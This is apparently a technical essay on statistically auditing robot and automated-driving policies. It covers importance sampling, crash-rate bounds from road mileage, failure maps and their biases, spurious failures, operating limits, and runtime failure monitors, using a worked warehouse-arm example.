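Random trials spend most of the budget on cardboard. The reweighting mentioned earlier, which statisticians call *importance sampling*, lets the auditor choose difficult parcels more often. It rests on rewriting the overall failure rate, with q(x) as the distribution from which the auditor draws the trials:

F = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

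The last expression is the average of f(x)p(x)/q(x) over draws from q. The auditor therefore draws n configurations from q, records yᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and calculates

F̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

On average this equals F, provided that q is above zero wherever failures can occur in use.

Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 trials on the full range of items the warehouse handles, but picks heavy plastic 40 times as often as it normally appears.

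| Parcel | Share in use, p | Share of trials, q | Weight, p/q | Drops | Drops × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard | 95% | 40% | 2.375 | 1 | 2.375 |
| Light, glossy plastic | 4% | 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Heavy, glossy plastic | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 240 | 6.0 |

The weighted drops add up to 8.775, so the estimate is 8.775/1,000 = 0.88%, close to the true 0.83%. The raw share of failures was 24.3%.

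The single cardboard drop contributes more than a quarter of the estimate. Without it the estimate would have been 0.64%, and with two such drops it would have been 1.12%. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.29 for 1,000 ordinary random trials. The improvement is modest because the auditor put too many trials on heavy plastic. The variance is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Here that means putting 78% of trials on cardboard, 7% on light plastic and 14% on heavy plastic, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.17 points.

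If every configuration either always passes or always fails, the best q is p restricted to the failures. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, try to approximate this q for simulated traffic. They estimate v(s), the probability that a collision will follow from state s, by working backwards from collisions. At each step they choose a disturbance x, such as another car speeding up, with probability p(x|s)v(s′)/v(s), where s′ is the state x leads to.

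In such a simulation, the weight of a trial is the product of p/q over all its steps, so the weights can be very unequal. In that paper's traffic model, the other cars behave normally in 97.6% of steps, and one of six kinds of disturbance occurs in the rest. If an auditor chose all seven options equally often, each normal step would multiply the weight by 6.8 and each major speed-up would multiply it by 0.007. After ten steps, a few trials could determine the whole estimate. The estimate depends just as much on the model's probabilities, which Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer set by hand because they had no driving data for the purpose. If major speed-ups were actually ten times as common, a collision that needs two of them would be about 100 times as likely.

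### A missed failure region

Importance sampling is least reliable where q is far smaller than p. Suppose that 2% of the warehouse's parcels are shrink-wrapped, in place of some of the cardboard ones, and that the arm drops all of them. The true failure rate is then about 2.8%. The search never found this problem, so the auditor gives shrink-wrap only one trial in 10,000. A run of 1,000 trials then has a 90% chance of including no shrink-wrap. In that case, the auditor would get roughly the result in the table, 0.88%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.35%. The auditor could not tell from the data that the true rate is about twice the top of that interval.

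If a shrink-wrapped parcel does turn up, its weight is 0.02/0.0001 = 200, and that one drop adds 20 percentage points to the estimate. The method is still correct on average, because occasional very large overestimates offset the frequent slight underestimates, but an auditor who runs it only once can't rely on that average.

A simple protection is to draw half the trials from ordinary traffic and half from the conditions the search concentrates on. Then q is always at least half of p, no weight exceeds 2, and 1,000 trials include about ten shrink-wrapped parcels. The same risk applies to the runway detector's estimated failure rate of 0.58%, which also came from trials chosen to find failures.

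Researchers have for years used importance sampling to speed up driving tests. The best-known case is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated traffic to make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments, then weighted the resulting crashes to match how often they would occur naturally. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes, so they removed the uneventful ones from the training data. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while software added the simulated traffic to what it perceived, and reported that this measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng treat the scarcity of safety-critical events as a general obstacle to both developing and testing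 these cars.

The speed-up applies only to estimating the crash rate in the modelled traffic. A crash that the traffic model cannot produce, such as one caused by a mattress falling off a lorry, has q = 0, so no weighting can include it in the estimate.

### What road mileage can now bound

Miles driven in service need no reweighting. If crashes happen independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm), and setting this to 5% gives m = 3.0/λ. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applies this calculation to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless fleet is at least as good takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

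Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas up to June 2026. The crash counts below are derived from its published percentages and differences. The bounds are exact Poisson bounds, the equivalent of the binomial bound for events counted over miles.

| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
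|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Death | 0 to 3 | 0.011 to 0.029 | 0.011 (US average, deaths) |

In the first three rows, Waymo's rates are well below the human rates. For serious injuries, even the upper bound is about a seventh of the human rate. The mileage is not yet enough to show the same for fatal crashes. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers. If any was fatal, the bound is higher. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) likewise notes that Waymo has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

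With this many miles, the results for common crashes depend more on the choice of human benchmark than on chance. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, its advantage in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The serious-injury figure has no such correction. Its count of three could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash marked "unknown" until it has the police report.

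The miles also come from several years of changing software, but the calculation assumes one unchanging policy. Comparing editions of Waymo's figures helps a little. The March 2026 edition also implies three serious crashes, in 220.6 million miles, so Waymo added none to the count over the next 50.7 million. That quarter alone supports a rate below 0.06 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate, although police reports from that quarter are the most likely to be missing.

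The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers. IIHS still depends on Waymo for the mileage and on companies for the crash reports, and its researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted only 22% of the 736 crashes that all companies reported with the automation engaged. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 37%.

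These averages also hide differences between cities and types of crash. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The human benchmarks leave out motorways, and Waymo says that none of the cities has significant snow, so this mileage does not bound the failure rate on a snowy motorway. It also does not bound the rate for any other company, because IIHS could find mileage only for Waymo.

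### Conservative Bayesian inference

Failure-free trials and miles accumulate slowly, so assessors also want to count other evidence, such as the vendor's own tests or the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference can include this evidence in a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the trials and is then updated with their results. Few people can defend a complete prior, so *conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two statements about the failure rate and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

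Suppose the auditor is willing to say, with probability θ, that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value u. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because among the rates up to ε this one makes a clean run least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above u, because among the rates that break the claim this one makes a clean run most likely. The confidence in the claim is then at least

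θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − u)ⁿ]

With ε = 0.1% and u = 1%, reaching 95% confidence takes the following numbers of clean trials:

| Prior probability θ that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The obvious objection is that the claim depends too heavily on the prior. An auditor who starts out 90% sure saves 216 of the usual 299 trials, entirely because of that prior. One who starts out 95% sure can approve the arm without running it. The prior usually rests on somebody's judgement of how well the vendor builds and tests its products, and the vendor benefits if that judgement is generous. It is hard to see what would justify 90% for a neural network trained on undisclosed data.

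The method's defenders can reply that it makes the assumption open to criticism, whereas an ordinary Bayesian analysis can hide it in the shape of the prior distribution. Under this method, if the auditor's only prior statement is about a rate of 0.1%, no number of clean trials will support a claim of 0.05%, because the least favourable prior can put all of θ's probability between the two rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to automated cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. They also warned that assumptions that only seem cautious can make the answer too optimistic.

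I think the objection applies to approval but not to reporting, because a stated θ does no harm if readers can replace it with their own. For example, a buyer who would set θ at only 50% can recalculate and find that 83 clean trials give 68% confidence, not 95%.

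## What a failure landscape does and does not say about safety

Many readers of an audit will look at little besides its map of failures. That map is harder to correct than a Bayesian calculation, which a buyer can redo with a different prior. Suppose a second vendor lends the warehouse an arm, and the auditor runs 44 trials with parcels that vary in mass and friction, using an optimiser to choose many of the trials. In this invented table, each cell gives the number of drops and trials, with that cell's share of the warehouse's traffic in brackets.

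| Friction | Up to 3 kg | 3 to 6 kg | 6 to 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 of 4 (8%) | 2 of 4 (3%) | 12 of 16 (1%) |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 of 4 (30%) | 1 of 4 (14%) | 2 of 4 (3%) |
| Above 0.5 | 0 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (12%) | No trials (4%) |

The trials don't support the conclusion that heavy, slippery parcels are the arm's only problem, or that it works well wherever the table shows no drops.

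### A cluster can show where the search went

The arm dropped 17 of 44 parcels, or 39%. Weighting each cell's drop rate by its share of traffic gives a very different figure:

3% × 50% + 1% × 75% + 14% × 25% + 3% × 50% = 7.25%

This estimate assumes that the trials in each cell resemble the parcels that normally belong in that cell, and it adds nothing to the rate for the empty cell. The heavy, slippery corner contains 71% of the recorded drops but accounts for about 10% of the weighted rate. Nearly half of that rate comes from the single drop in the middle of the table. If the arm had held on to that parcel, the estimate would be 3.75%.

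In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) tested an automated parking system in a simulator, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. They varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian set off. A genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, searched for tests in which the car came as close to the pedestrian as possible while moving as fast as possible. In one run of 2,000 tests, it found 429 failures (21%), while 2,000 random tests found 89 (4%). On an even grid of 15,625 tests across the whole range, 558 failed (3.6%), so the guided search's failure share was about six times the grid's. Even the grid's 3.6% isn't a failure rate in use, because a grid treats every speed as equally common.

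The 89 random failures also covered the failure region better than the 429 guided ones. Sorokin and colleagues measured coverage as the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the search had found. If grid points 1, 2 and 3 fail and the search found only point 1, the distances are 0, 1 and 2, and the average is 1. Over ten runs, the average was 0.07 for random tests, 0.23 for NSGA-II, and 0.15 for a version of NSGA-II with an added reward for variety.

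Their explanation is that a search with two aims converges on the *Pareto front*, the set of tests that cannot be made more severe in one respect without becoming milder in the other. This front is a curve, but the failures fill an area, so the tests cluster along the curve and leave the rest of the area untested.

Random testing is still not the best choice everywhere. NSGA-II found its first failure sooner. Under the strictest definition of failure, only 0.4% of the grid failed, and the coverage of NSGA-II and random testing no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. With more variables and rarer failures, random testing may find almost no failures to map. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) reports such a case with four variables, where optimised samples identified the hazardous regions much better than random ones.

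A search can also aim for coverage directly. *LAMBDA* (2024) describes a search that covered 95% of the target region 33 times faster than random search on a two-variable mathematical function, and 6,000 times faster on a five-variable one. *TESTNAV* (2026) reports that a Pareto-guided search scored 38% higher than random search at recovering the Pareto front. That result is consistent with Sorokin and colleagues' point that the front is only a small part of the failure region.

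An auditor should state what the search was trying to find. The driving studies that Zhong and colleagues survey look for the first failure, the most severe one, or as many different ones as possible, and each aim produces a different pattern of failures on the map. Running a 15,625-point grid for comparison is rarely practical in an audit, but the auditor can add perhaps fifty evenly spread trials. If one of them fails far from every failure that the search found, the search has missed a region of failures.

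### Blank areas

The table's bottom-right corner is empty because nobody tested it, whereas the arm was tested in the cells beside it and passed. A fitted surrogate can hide this difference. A logistic regression on the 44 trials, with the three bands of each variable coded as 0, 1 and 2, predicts a 22% drop rate in the empty corner. A coloured map would give the corner a shade between those of two tested cells, whose predicted rates are 13% and 36%. But the 95% interval for the corner runs from about 2% to 83%, even assuming the model has the right form. Depending on the corner's true drop rate, the weighted rate could be anywhere from 7.25% to 11.25%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other cells.

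The clean cells are not well tested either. By the zero-failure formula, four passes show only that the drop rate is below 53%.

A summary of coverage can also hide a gap. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested G-Maneuver, a controller that makes a car perform a J-turn, in which it reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. They ran all 1,152 combinations of six settings in the CARLA simulator, then checked how many of the 195 passes an adaptive search would have found. The search found 181 in 631 trials, but it missed two small groups of passes in regions where all 68 of its trials had failed.

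The search nevertheless scored a perfect 1 on a coverage index. For each variable, the index takes the share of values that appear in at least one trial, then averages these shares. It doesn't count combinations, so the score was unaffected by the fact that the search had missed one of the twelve combinations of the two settings that control when the car starts and stops turning. The warehouse's table would also score 1, because all three mass bands and all three friction bands appear in it.

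A usable map shows the number of trials in each cell and marks untested cells with hatching so that readers don't mistake them for cells with a low failure rate. For a continuous surrogate, the auditor can plot the trials as dots and add a second map alongside showing the width of the uncertainty interval.

### Failures that rise along an axis

In the warehouse's table, drops become more common as parcels get heavier. But heavy parcels often come in larger boxes, and the gripper may be dropping them because of their width. The auditor can test this by putting weights in small boxes and light filling in large ones. If the arm holds small 8 kg boxes and drops large 2 kg ones, a weight limit would keep out the wrong parcels. Mass might still predict drops well at this warehouse, but would stop doing so if a new customer sent large boxes of crisps.

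Chandra Shekar and colleagues accept that their J-turn trials cannot separate the effect of fog from that of the car's initial speed. G-Maneuver passed 20.1% of trials in clear weather and only 4.9% in fog, but the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s at the start of the fog trials. Friction doesn't explain the drop, because rain made the simulated road more slippery than fog did and the controller passed 22.6% of the rain trials. Separating the two effects would require fog trials from a standstill and clear-weather trials with the car already rolling.

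More trials of the original kind would not separate the effect of fog from that of the rolling start, since every extra fog trial would also start with the car rolling. To test a suspected cause, an auditor has to change that variable while holding the others fixed.

### Spurious and unavoidable failures

Some failures are caused by an impossible test or a simulator error rather than by the policy. In the J-turn study, the simulator's built-in scoring rejected 73 trials that met the study's own criteria, only because the simulator had registered collisions while resetting the scene.

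A less obvious candidate in the same study is the set of trials in which the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene. All of these trials failed, probably because the suspension was still settling, and they made up a quarter of the total. Real cars don't begin a manoeuvre half a second after being placed on the road, although a car that has just hit a bump might be in a similar state. Leaving these trials out raises the overall pass rate from 16.9% to 22.6%.

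Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, developed a way to find impossible tests systematically. They call a failure *spurious* if the test violates the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. Their method runs as follows:

1. Run a set of varied tests, adding more of whichever outcome is rarer.
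2. Train several surrogates on the results and use whichever is currently the most accurate to predict new ones. Run the real system only if the predicted verdict is too close to call.
3. Learn rules of the form "if these inputs lie in these ranges, the test fails".
4. Keep the rules whose tests all failed, and ask an expert or consult the documentation to find out whether the conditions were reasonable.

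One of their systems was an aircraft autopilot that had to reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. The method learned a rule that the autopilot always failed if the pilot kept the nose pointing steeply down and the throttle nearly closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, the aircraft cannot climb in those conditions. Jodat and colleagues confirmed 47 of 56 autopilot rules as spurious in this way and could not decide about the other nine.

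The expert check in step 4 is essential, because a rule that predicts guaranteed failure may equally describe a serious defect, such as an arm that always drops shrink-wrapped parcels. The learned models also make mistakes. On average across 16 test problems, 72% of the tests they predicted would fail did fail. None of these systems was a learned robot policy, so how well the method works with camera images as inputs is still unknown.

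A test can also be physically possible but impossible to pass. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 needs about 14 m to stop, even if it brakes instantly. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, no controller can avoid a collision by braking. But if the trial had started earlier, a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h beside the parked cars and needed only about 5 m to stop. Starting the trial at 50 km/h therefore makes the collision look unavoidable, even if the policy would have chosen that speed itself.

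Misbehaviour by other people can also make it unclear whether a failed trial should count against the system. In their review of driving research, Zhang and colleagues say the system falls short if it cannot cope with tolerable misbehaviour, but they treat anything worse as outside the declared domain. They add that the border is vague because no known method defines a domain completely. The auditor should therefore set the rule for excluding trials before seeing the results, and report the failure rate with and without the excluded trials.

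Suppose five of the twelve drops in the warehouse's heavy, slippery cell involved parcels the arm's motors cannot lift. Excluding those five trials leaves 7 drops in 11 trials, which is still a serious failure rate. The five also deserve a separate note, because a safe arm should refuse a parcel it cannot lift.

### Completing the task safely

A map of task failures does not show how dangerous each failure or success was. Suppose the recordings show that most of the heavy parcels slipped a few centimetres back onto the conveyor and broke nothing, but that in two of the twelve trials with light parcels, the arm swung within 10 cm of a packer's head before placing the parcel correctly. The left-hand column, which has no drops and covers 63% of the traffic, would then contain the most dangerous behaviour in the audit.

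Zhang and colleagues describe how a fault can be harmless in driving. Glare may make a camera miss the car ahead for one frame, but the software that tracks objects over time fills the gap. An auditor who counted every missed frame as a failure would greatly overstate the risk.

The J-turn study shows how much the choice of measure can matter. G-Maneuver succeeded at the task in 215 trials, turning the car 180 degrees, give or take 10. But 20 of those trials left the car in a dangerous state, still spinning or sliding when normal driving was due to resume.

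The simulator's built-in score accepted a final heading within 25 degrees of the target and included the time after the manoeuvre had ended. By this measure, the best combination of settings started the turn at 18 m/s and stopped turning at 105 degrees, with a 54.2% success rate. Under the stricter test, that combination never succeeded, so a buyer who relied on the built-in score would have chosen one of the worst settings. The car typically turned through only 158 degrees before the controller handed over, then coasted the rest of the way.

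Auditors can avoid much of this by drawing two maps from the same recordings, one for failed tasks and one for dangerous events. Video from the places where the maps differ is worth watching.

### Policies tuned to known tests

As Casper and colleagues warned, a developer who knows the tests may fix only the cases they cover. This can happen without intent to cheat. G-Maneuver's developers refined it on dry asphalt from one starting state, where it reportedly succeeded 90.11% of the time. Across the 1,152 new conditions, with the same 10-degree tolerance, it succeeded 18.7% of the time, or 16.9% if the car also had to be stable at the end.

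The drop is evidence that the first score did not carry over, but it overstates the difference. The new tests changed the weather and starting state, but they also changed two of the controller's own settings, the reverse speed at which it starts turning and the angle at which it stops. Half of the twelve combinations of these settings failed every trial. The best combination passed 56.2% of its trials, or 75% without the half-second starts. That is still well below 90%, even though picking the best of twelve combinations biases the pass rate upward.

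A real car completed two J-turns, with heading changes of 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, which confirms the simulator's prediction that the manoeuvre is possible at low speed. The trials can't confirm the simulated failures, because the team chose conditions in which the simulator predicted success. They did expose an error in the simulator's physics, which gave sideways forces of up to about 4.9 times gravity, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. The simulator's map of completed turns may still be useful, even though its map of forces is not.

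The auditor can check whether a vendor has tuned its arm to the warehouse's tests by preparing two sets of equal difficulty and showing the vendor only one. Suppose the updated arm passes all 44 known tests but fails 8 of 44 hidden ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the updated arm, all eight failures would fall in the hidden set by chance only about once in 360 times. Once the vendor has seen the hidden tests, the auditor needs new ones for the next update.

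### What the map is good for

A landscape can refute a claim of reliability even if a biased search produced it. Suppose the vendor promises that the arm will succeed at least 95% of the time with every parcel it can lift. If that were true, the chance of seven or more drops in the 11 remaining heavy, slippery trials would be less than one in four million. This bound holds even though the optimiser chose those parcels, because the promise covers every parcel the arm can lift.

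The map also helps the vendor decide what training data to collect. Sagar and colleagues improved a cube-lifting policy more with data from well-chosen failures than with a larger set covering all known failures. If the goal is fewer drops per day, the table suggests that the warehouse's vendor should start with parcels of 3 to 6 kg with medium friction, provided that further trials confirm the 25% drop rate there, rather than with heavy, slippery parcels, where the arm most obviously needs help.

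The auditor should choose the next tests by how much each cell could still change the overall drop rate. Heavy, slippery parcels make up 1% of the traffic, so results there can move the overall rate by at most one percentage point. Light parcels with medium friction make up 30%. The arm dropped none of them in four trials, but their drop rate could still be as high as 53%, which would add 16 points to the overall rate. Another 26 trials without a drop would cut that to about 3 points, so this is the most useful cell to test next.

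## Setting an operating limit and keeping it valid

After running more trials in the cells of the map that had too few, the warehouse has to turn the map into a rule that the conveyor can apply to each arriving parcel, such as "glossy parcels up to 5 kg go to the arm, and heavier ones go to a packer". The weight limit depends on how many drops the warehouse will tolerate, how much it trusts the map and how accurate its scale is.

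### From a map to a rule

The tolerated failure probability τ should depend on the harm a failure causes. If using the arm saves 30 cents per parcel and a drop costs €30 on average, the arm breaks even at a failure probability of 0.30/30 = 1%. For glassware, where a drop costs €300, it breaks even at 0.1%, so glassware needs its own limit.

The acceptable rate for injuries is far lower, too low for trials to support. Suppose the arm handles 5,000 parcels a day on 300 days a year, and the warehouse will accept at most one injury in ten years. That is one injury in 15 million parcels. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that rate would take about 45 million clean trials, or thirty years of the arm's work. Protection for the packers therefore has to come from something that works whatever the policy does, such as a fence.

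With τ at 1%, the limit should be set where the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range crosses 1%. Suppose that for glossy parcels the best estimate crosses 1% at 6 kg and the upper end crosses at 5.2 kg. A 6 kg limit would be about as likely to be too high as too low, so the warehouse should start from 5.2 kg.

The scale adds its own error. If its readings scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, a displayed limit of 5.0 kg is two standard deviations below 5.2 kg, and a 5.2 kg parcel will still read under the limit about 2% of the time. The warehouse can skip this margin if the auditor used the same scale in the trials and based the map on its readings, because the map then already includes the error.

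If a variable can change during operation, its limit also needs a margin for response time. Suppose a driver-assistance system is reliable down to 100 m of visibility, its fog sensor takes 10 seconds to respond, and the driver takes another 10 seconds to resume control. If visibility can fall by 2 m per second, it can drop 40 m in that time, so the system has to start the handover at 140 m. Switching back on only above about 160 m would keep the system from handing over repeatedly in patchy fog.

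The rule also has to specify what happens outside the limit. An overweight parcel that is still on the conveyor can travel on to a packer. If the arm detects the problem halfway through a lift, stopping immediately may leave a slipping parcel in the air, so lowering it slowly is probably better. A missing reading should count as outside the limit. The auditor should test these responses too, since an arm that lifts well may still lower a parcel badly.

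The fresh trials that bound the failure rate should run with the whole rule switched on, so that parcels the scale misreads count in the result.

### Limits that the robot cannot check

An operating limit can be enforced only if the machine can measure the relevant variable early enough to act on it. *ROBOGATE* suggests requiring friction above 0.49, but an arm that cannot sense friction until it has gripped the parcel would measure it too late to apply that rule.

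*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how to write limits in this form for a self-parking car. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces it back through a fault tree (a diagram of the events that could cause the hazard) to conditions such as fog. Each condition gets a data type, a unit and a threshold that a computer can compare with the current reading. Fog, for example, is measured as visibility in metres, with 0 to 60 m as the thickest band.

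They then refine the thresholds with a decision tree, which learns if-then rules from simulated runs. The printed rules show why a person needs to check them before a vehicle uses them. At 60 km/h in 1 cm of rain per hour, with every other variable the same, one rule permits driving and another forbids it. In heavier rain at that speed, the rules permit driving when the fog value is below 2,615 and forbid it above that. If the value is visibility in metres, as in the paper's table, the rules permit driving only in the thicker fog.

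The warehouse can use several substitutes for friction. One is the type of object: the arm takes only parcels whose label lists an approved wrapping. This is cheap, but it depends on accurate labels and excludes easy parcels along with hard ones.

An operating limit can also use a *proxy*, a measurable variable that correlates with the one that matters. Suppose a gloss sensor combined with the scale diverts 95% of heavy plastic parcels and, by mistake, 3% of all others. With the parcel mix used earlier, the arm's failure rate falls from 0.83% to about 0.26%, close to the 0.23% it would reach if no heavy plastic got through. But if heavy plastic rises from 1% of traffic to 20%, replacing cardboard, twenty times as many heavy plastic parcels get past the same sensor and the failure rate rises to 1.0%. A limit based on a proxy is therefore valid only for a stated mix of parcels.

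The remaining option is to watch *behaviour*. The arm could raise each parcel by 2 cm and put it back down if it slips. This tests the grip itself, but it adds time to every parcel and gives no warning of wrapping that tears suddenly later in the lift.

### Monitors that watch the policy

A *runtime monitor* extends the last idea from slip to failures in general. It tracks the policy during each run and raises an alarm if the run seems to be going wrong, so it may catch problems that no operating variable reveals.

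*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads only the policy's actions. Many recent policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. The monitor measures how much each new plan disagrees with the previous one where they overlap, and how large the planned movements are. A small network combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and the task description to give a failure probability. The alarm threshold is set using the highest failure probability from each of a set of successful runs. With 99 such runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 15%, the threshold is the 85th lowest of these values.

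The monitor needs the planned movements but not the weights or activations, so a warehouse that can only watch the arm would have to ask the vendor for those plans. The guarantee on false alarms holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's activations instead. Its monitor, MIND, converts the activations into a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Many of the features track one recognisable thing, such as "the gripper is about to close". MIND keeps a feature's name only if the name is right at least 90% of the time on runs that were not used to choose it. The alarm score is a weighted sum of the named features' recent activity, so the monitor can also report which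 features raised the score. These explanations are not yet dependable. A language model that turned the monitor's record into a diagnosis named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 simulated cases with the policy OpenVLA.

Operating limits also depend on working sensors. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) look for faulty sensors on a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. They fit a simple model that approximates the policy's joint commands as a regular gait plus a correction from each sensor. When the corrections become abnormal, a monitor treats the sensor that contributes most to them as the likely fault and replaces or adjusts its reading before it reaches the policy.

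| | Huang and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Planned actions | Internal activations | Sensor inputs and actions |
| Task | Predict failure early in a run | Detect failure during a run | Find and correct a faulty sensor |
| Main test data | Five pairings of policy and simulator, up to 50 runs per task | 77 failed and 88 successful simulated runs of the policy π0.5 | 640 simulated runs with a fault, 64 without |
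| Detection | Average AUC 0.758 over the first quarter of a run | AUC 0.991 over whole runs, 99% of failures caught | Alarm in 454 of 640 faulty runs |
| False alarms | Threshold set for at most 15% | 3% | 0 of 64 |
| Physical robot | Right in 6 of 12 and 5 of 12 trials | AUC 0.70 and 0.60, or 0.84 and 0.70 for the best variants | Not tested |

These figures are not comparable, because AUC, the ranking score used earlier for *ROBOGATE*'s risk model, depends heavily on how much of each run the monitor sees. In Huang and colleagues' appendix, for one policy and simulator, the same kind of monitor has an AUC of 0.769 on the first quarter of a run and 0.986 on the whole run. When Ahmed and colleagues had to restrict MIND to the opening frames of two other tasks, its AUCs were 0.58 and 0.72.

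Ziegler and colleagues instead measure how well a monitor detects sensor faults. The robot failed to walk properly in 29 of their 64 fault-free runs, some of which included a hard push, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm because no sensor was at fault. As a detector of failures in general, it would have missed all 29. A fair comparison would run every monitor on the same recordings, with the same false-alarm rate and the same deadline for raising an alarm, such as one second before the parcel falls.

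The results on physical robots are much weaker. Huang and colleagues ran ActProbe on recordings of 24 trials, using a threshold set in simulation. It was right in six of 12 trials in one set and five of 12 in the other. These scores are no evidence of skill, because either always raising an alarm or never raising one would be right in at least six of any 12 trials. ActProbe did beat two other monitors on the same recordings. In simulation, on tasks absent from training, it also beat a monitor that reads internal activations, by an average of 9 points.

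MIND's physical tests covered 41 attempts at two tasks, and the confidence intervals for its main version include 0.5, the score for guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, leaving little of the failure to detect. The best variant on the first task caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in eight successes. Ahmed and colleagues had fixed the list of variants in advance but picked the best one from the results, which biases its result upward.

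The sensor monitor's speed is a concern because nearly all of its alarms came 5.5 seconds into the run, the earliest its rules allow, although the faults were present from the start. Correcting the suspected sensor raised the number of successful walks from 259 to 382 out of 640. Ten of the 37 fault types were included in the tests because an early version of the method did well on them, so another set of faults might show a smaller improvement. The method also relies on a regular gait, which a parcel-lifting arm does not have. The warehouse could check its scale more simply by weighing a known 5 kg block every morning.

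Too many false alarms may make a monitor impractical. The arm drops 0.23% of the parcels it is allowed to handle, or about two in 1,000. A monitor with a 15% false-alarm rate would stop the arm about 150 times per 1,000 parcels, and even if it caught every drop, only one alarm in 66 would be genuine. With a 3% false-alarm rate, one in 14 would be genuine. Lowering the permitted rate to 0.1% requires at least 999 successful calibration runs under Huang and colleagues' rule. It also raises the alarm threshold, so the monitor would miss more failures.

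### What ends an audit's validity

An audit describes one policy on one machine in one setting, and a change to any of them can make it out of date.

| Change | What the warehouse can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The variables, the definition of failure and the old map as a guide | Old failures, trials near the limit, fresh random trials and the monitor's calibration |
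| New gripper or camera | The same | All of the above, plus the paired trials that check the simulator |
| New mix of familiar parcels | Failure rates for each kind of parcel | The overall rate, with new weights for each kind, and trials of any kind that has become common but has few results |
| New kind of parcel | Results for the other kinds | Trials of the new kind before the arm handles it in normal work |

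A vendor's update often targets known failures, so retesting only those can be misleading. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate on heavy plastic from 60% to 20% but raises it on cardboard from 0.2% to 1%. Forty trials with heavy plastic would produce about 8 drops instead of 24. But the overall failure rate would rise from 0.83% to 1.19%, and the rate on parcels that the rule lets through would rise from 0.23% to 1%. The auditor needs a fresh random sample of ordinary parcels to detect this. At the new rate, 299 cardboard parcels would give a 95% chance of at least one drop.

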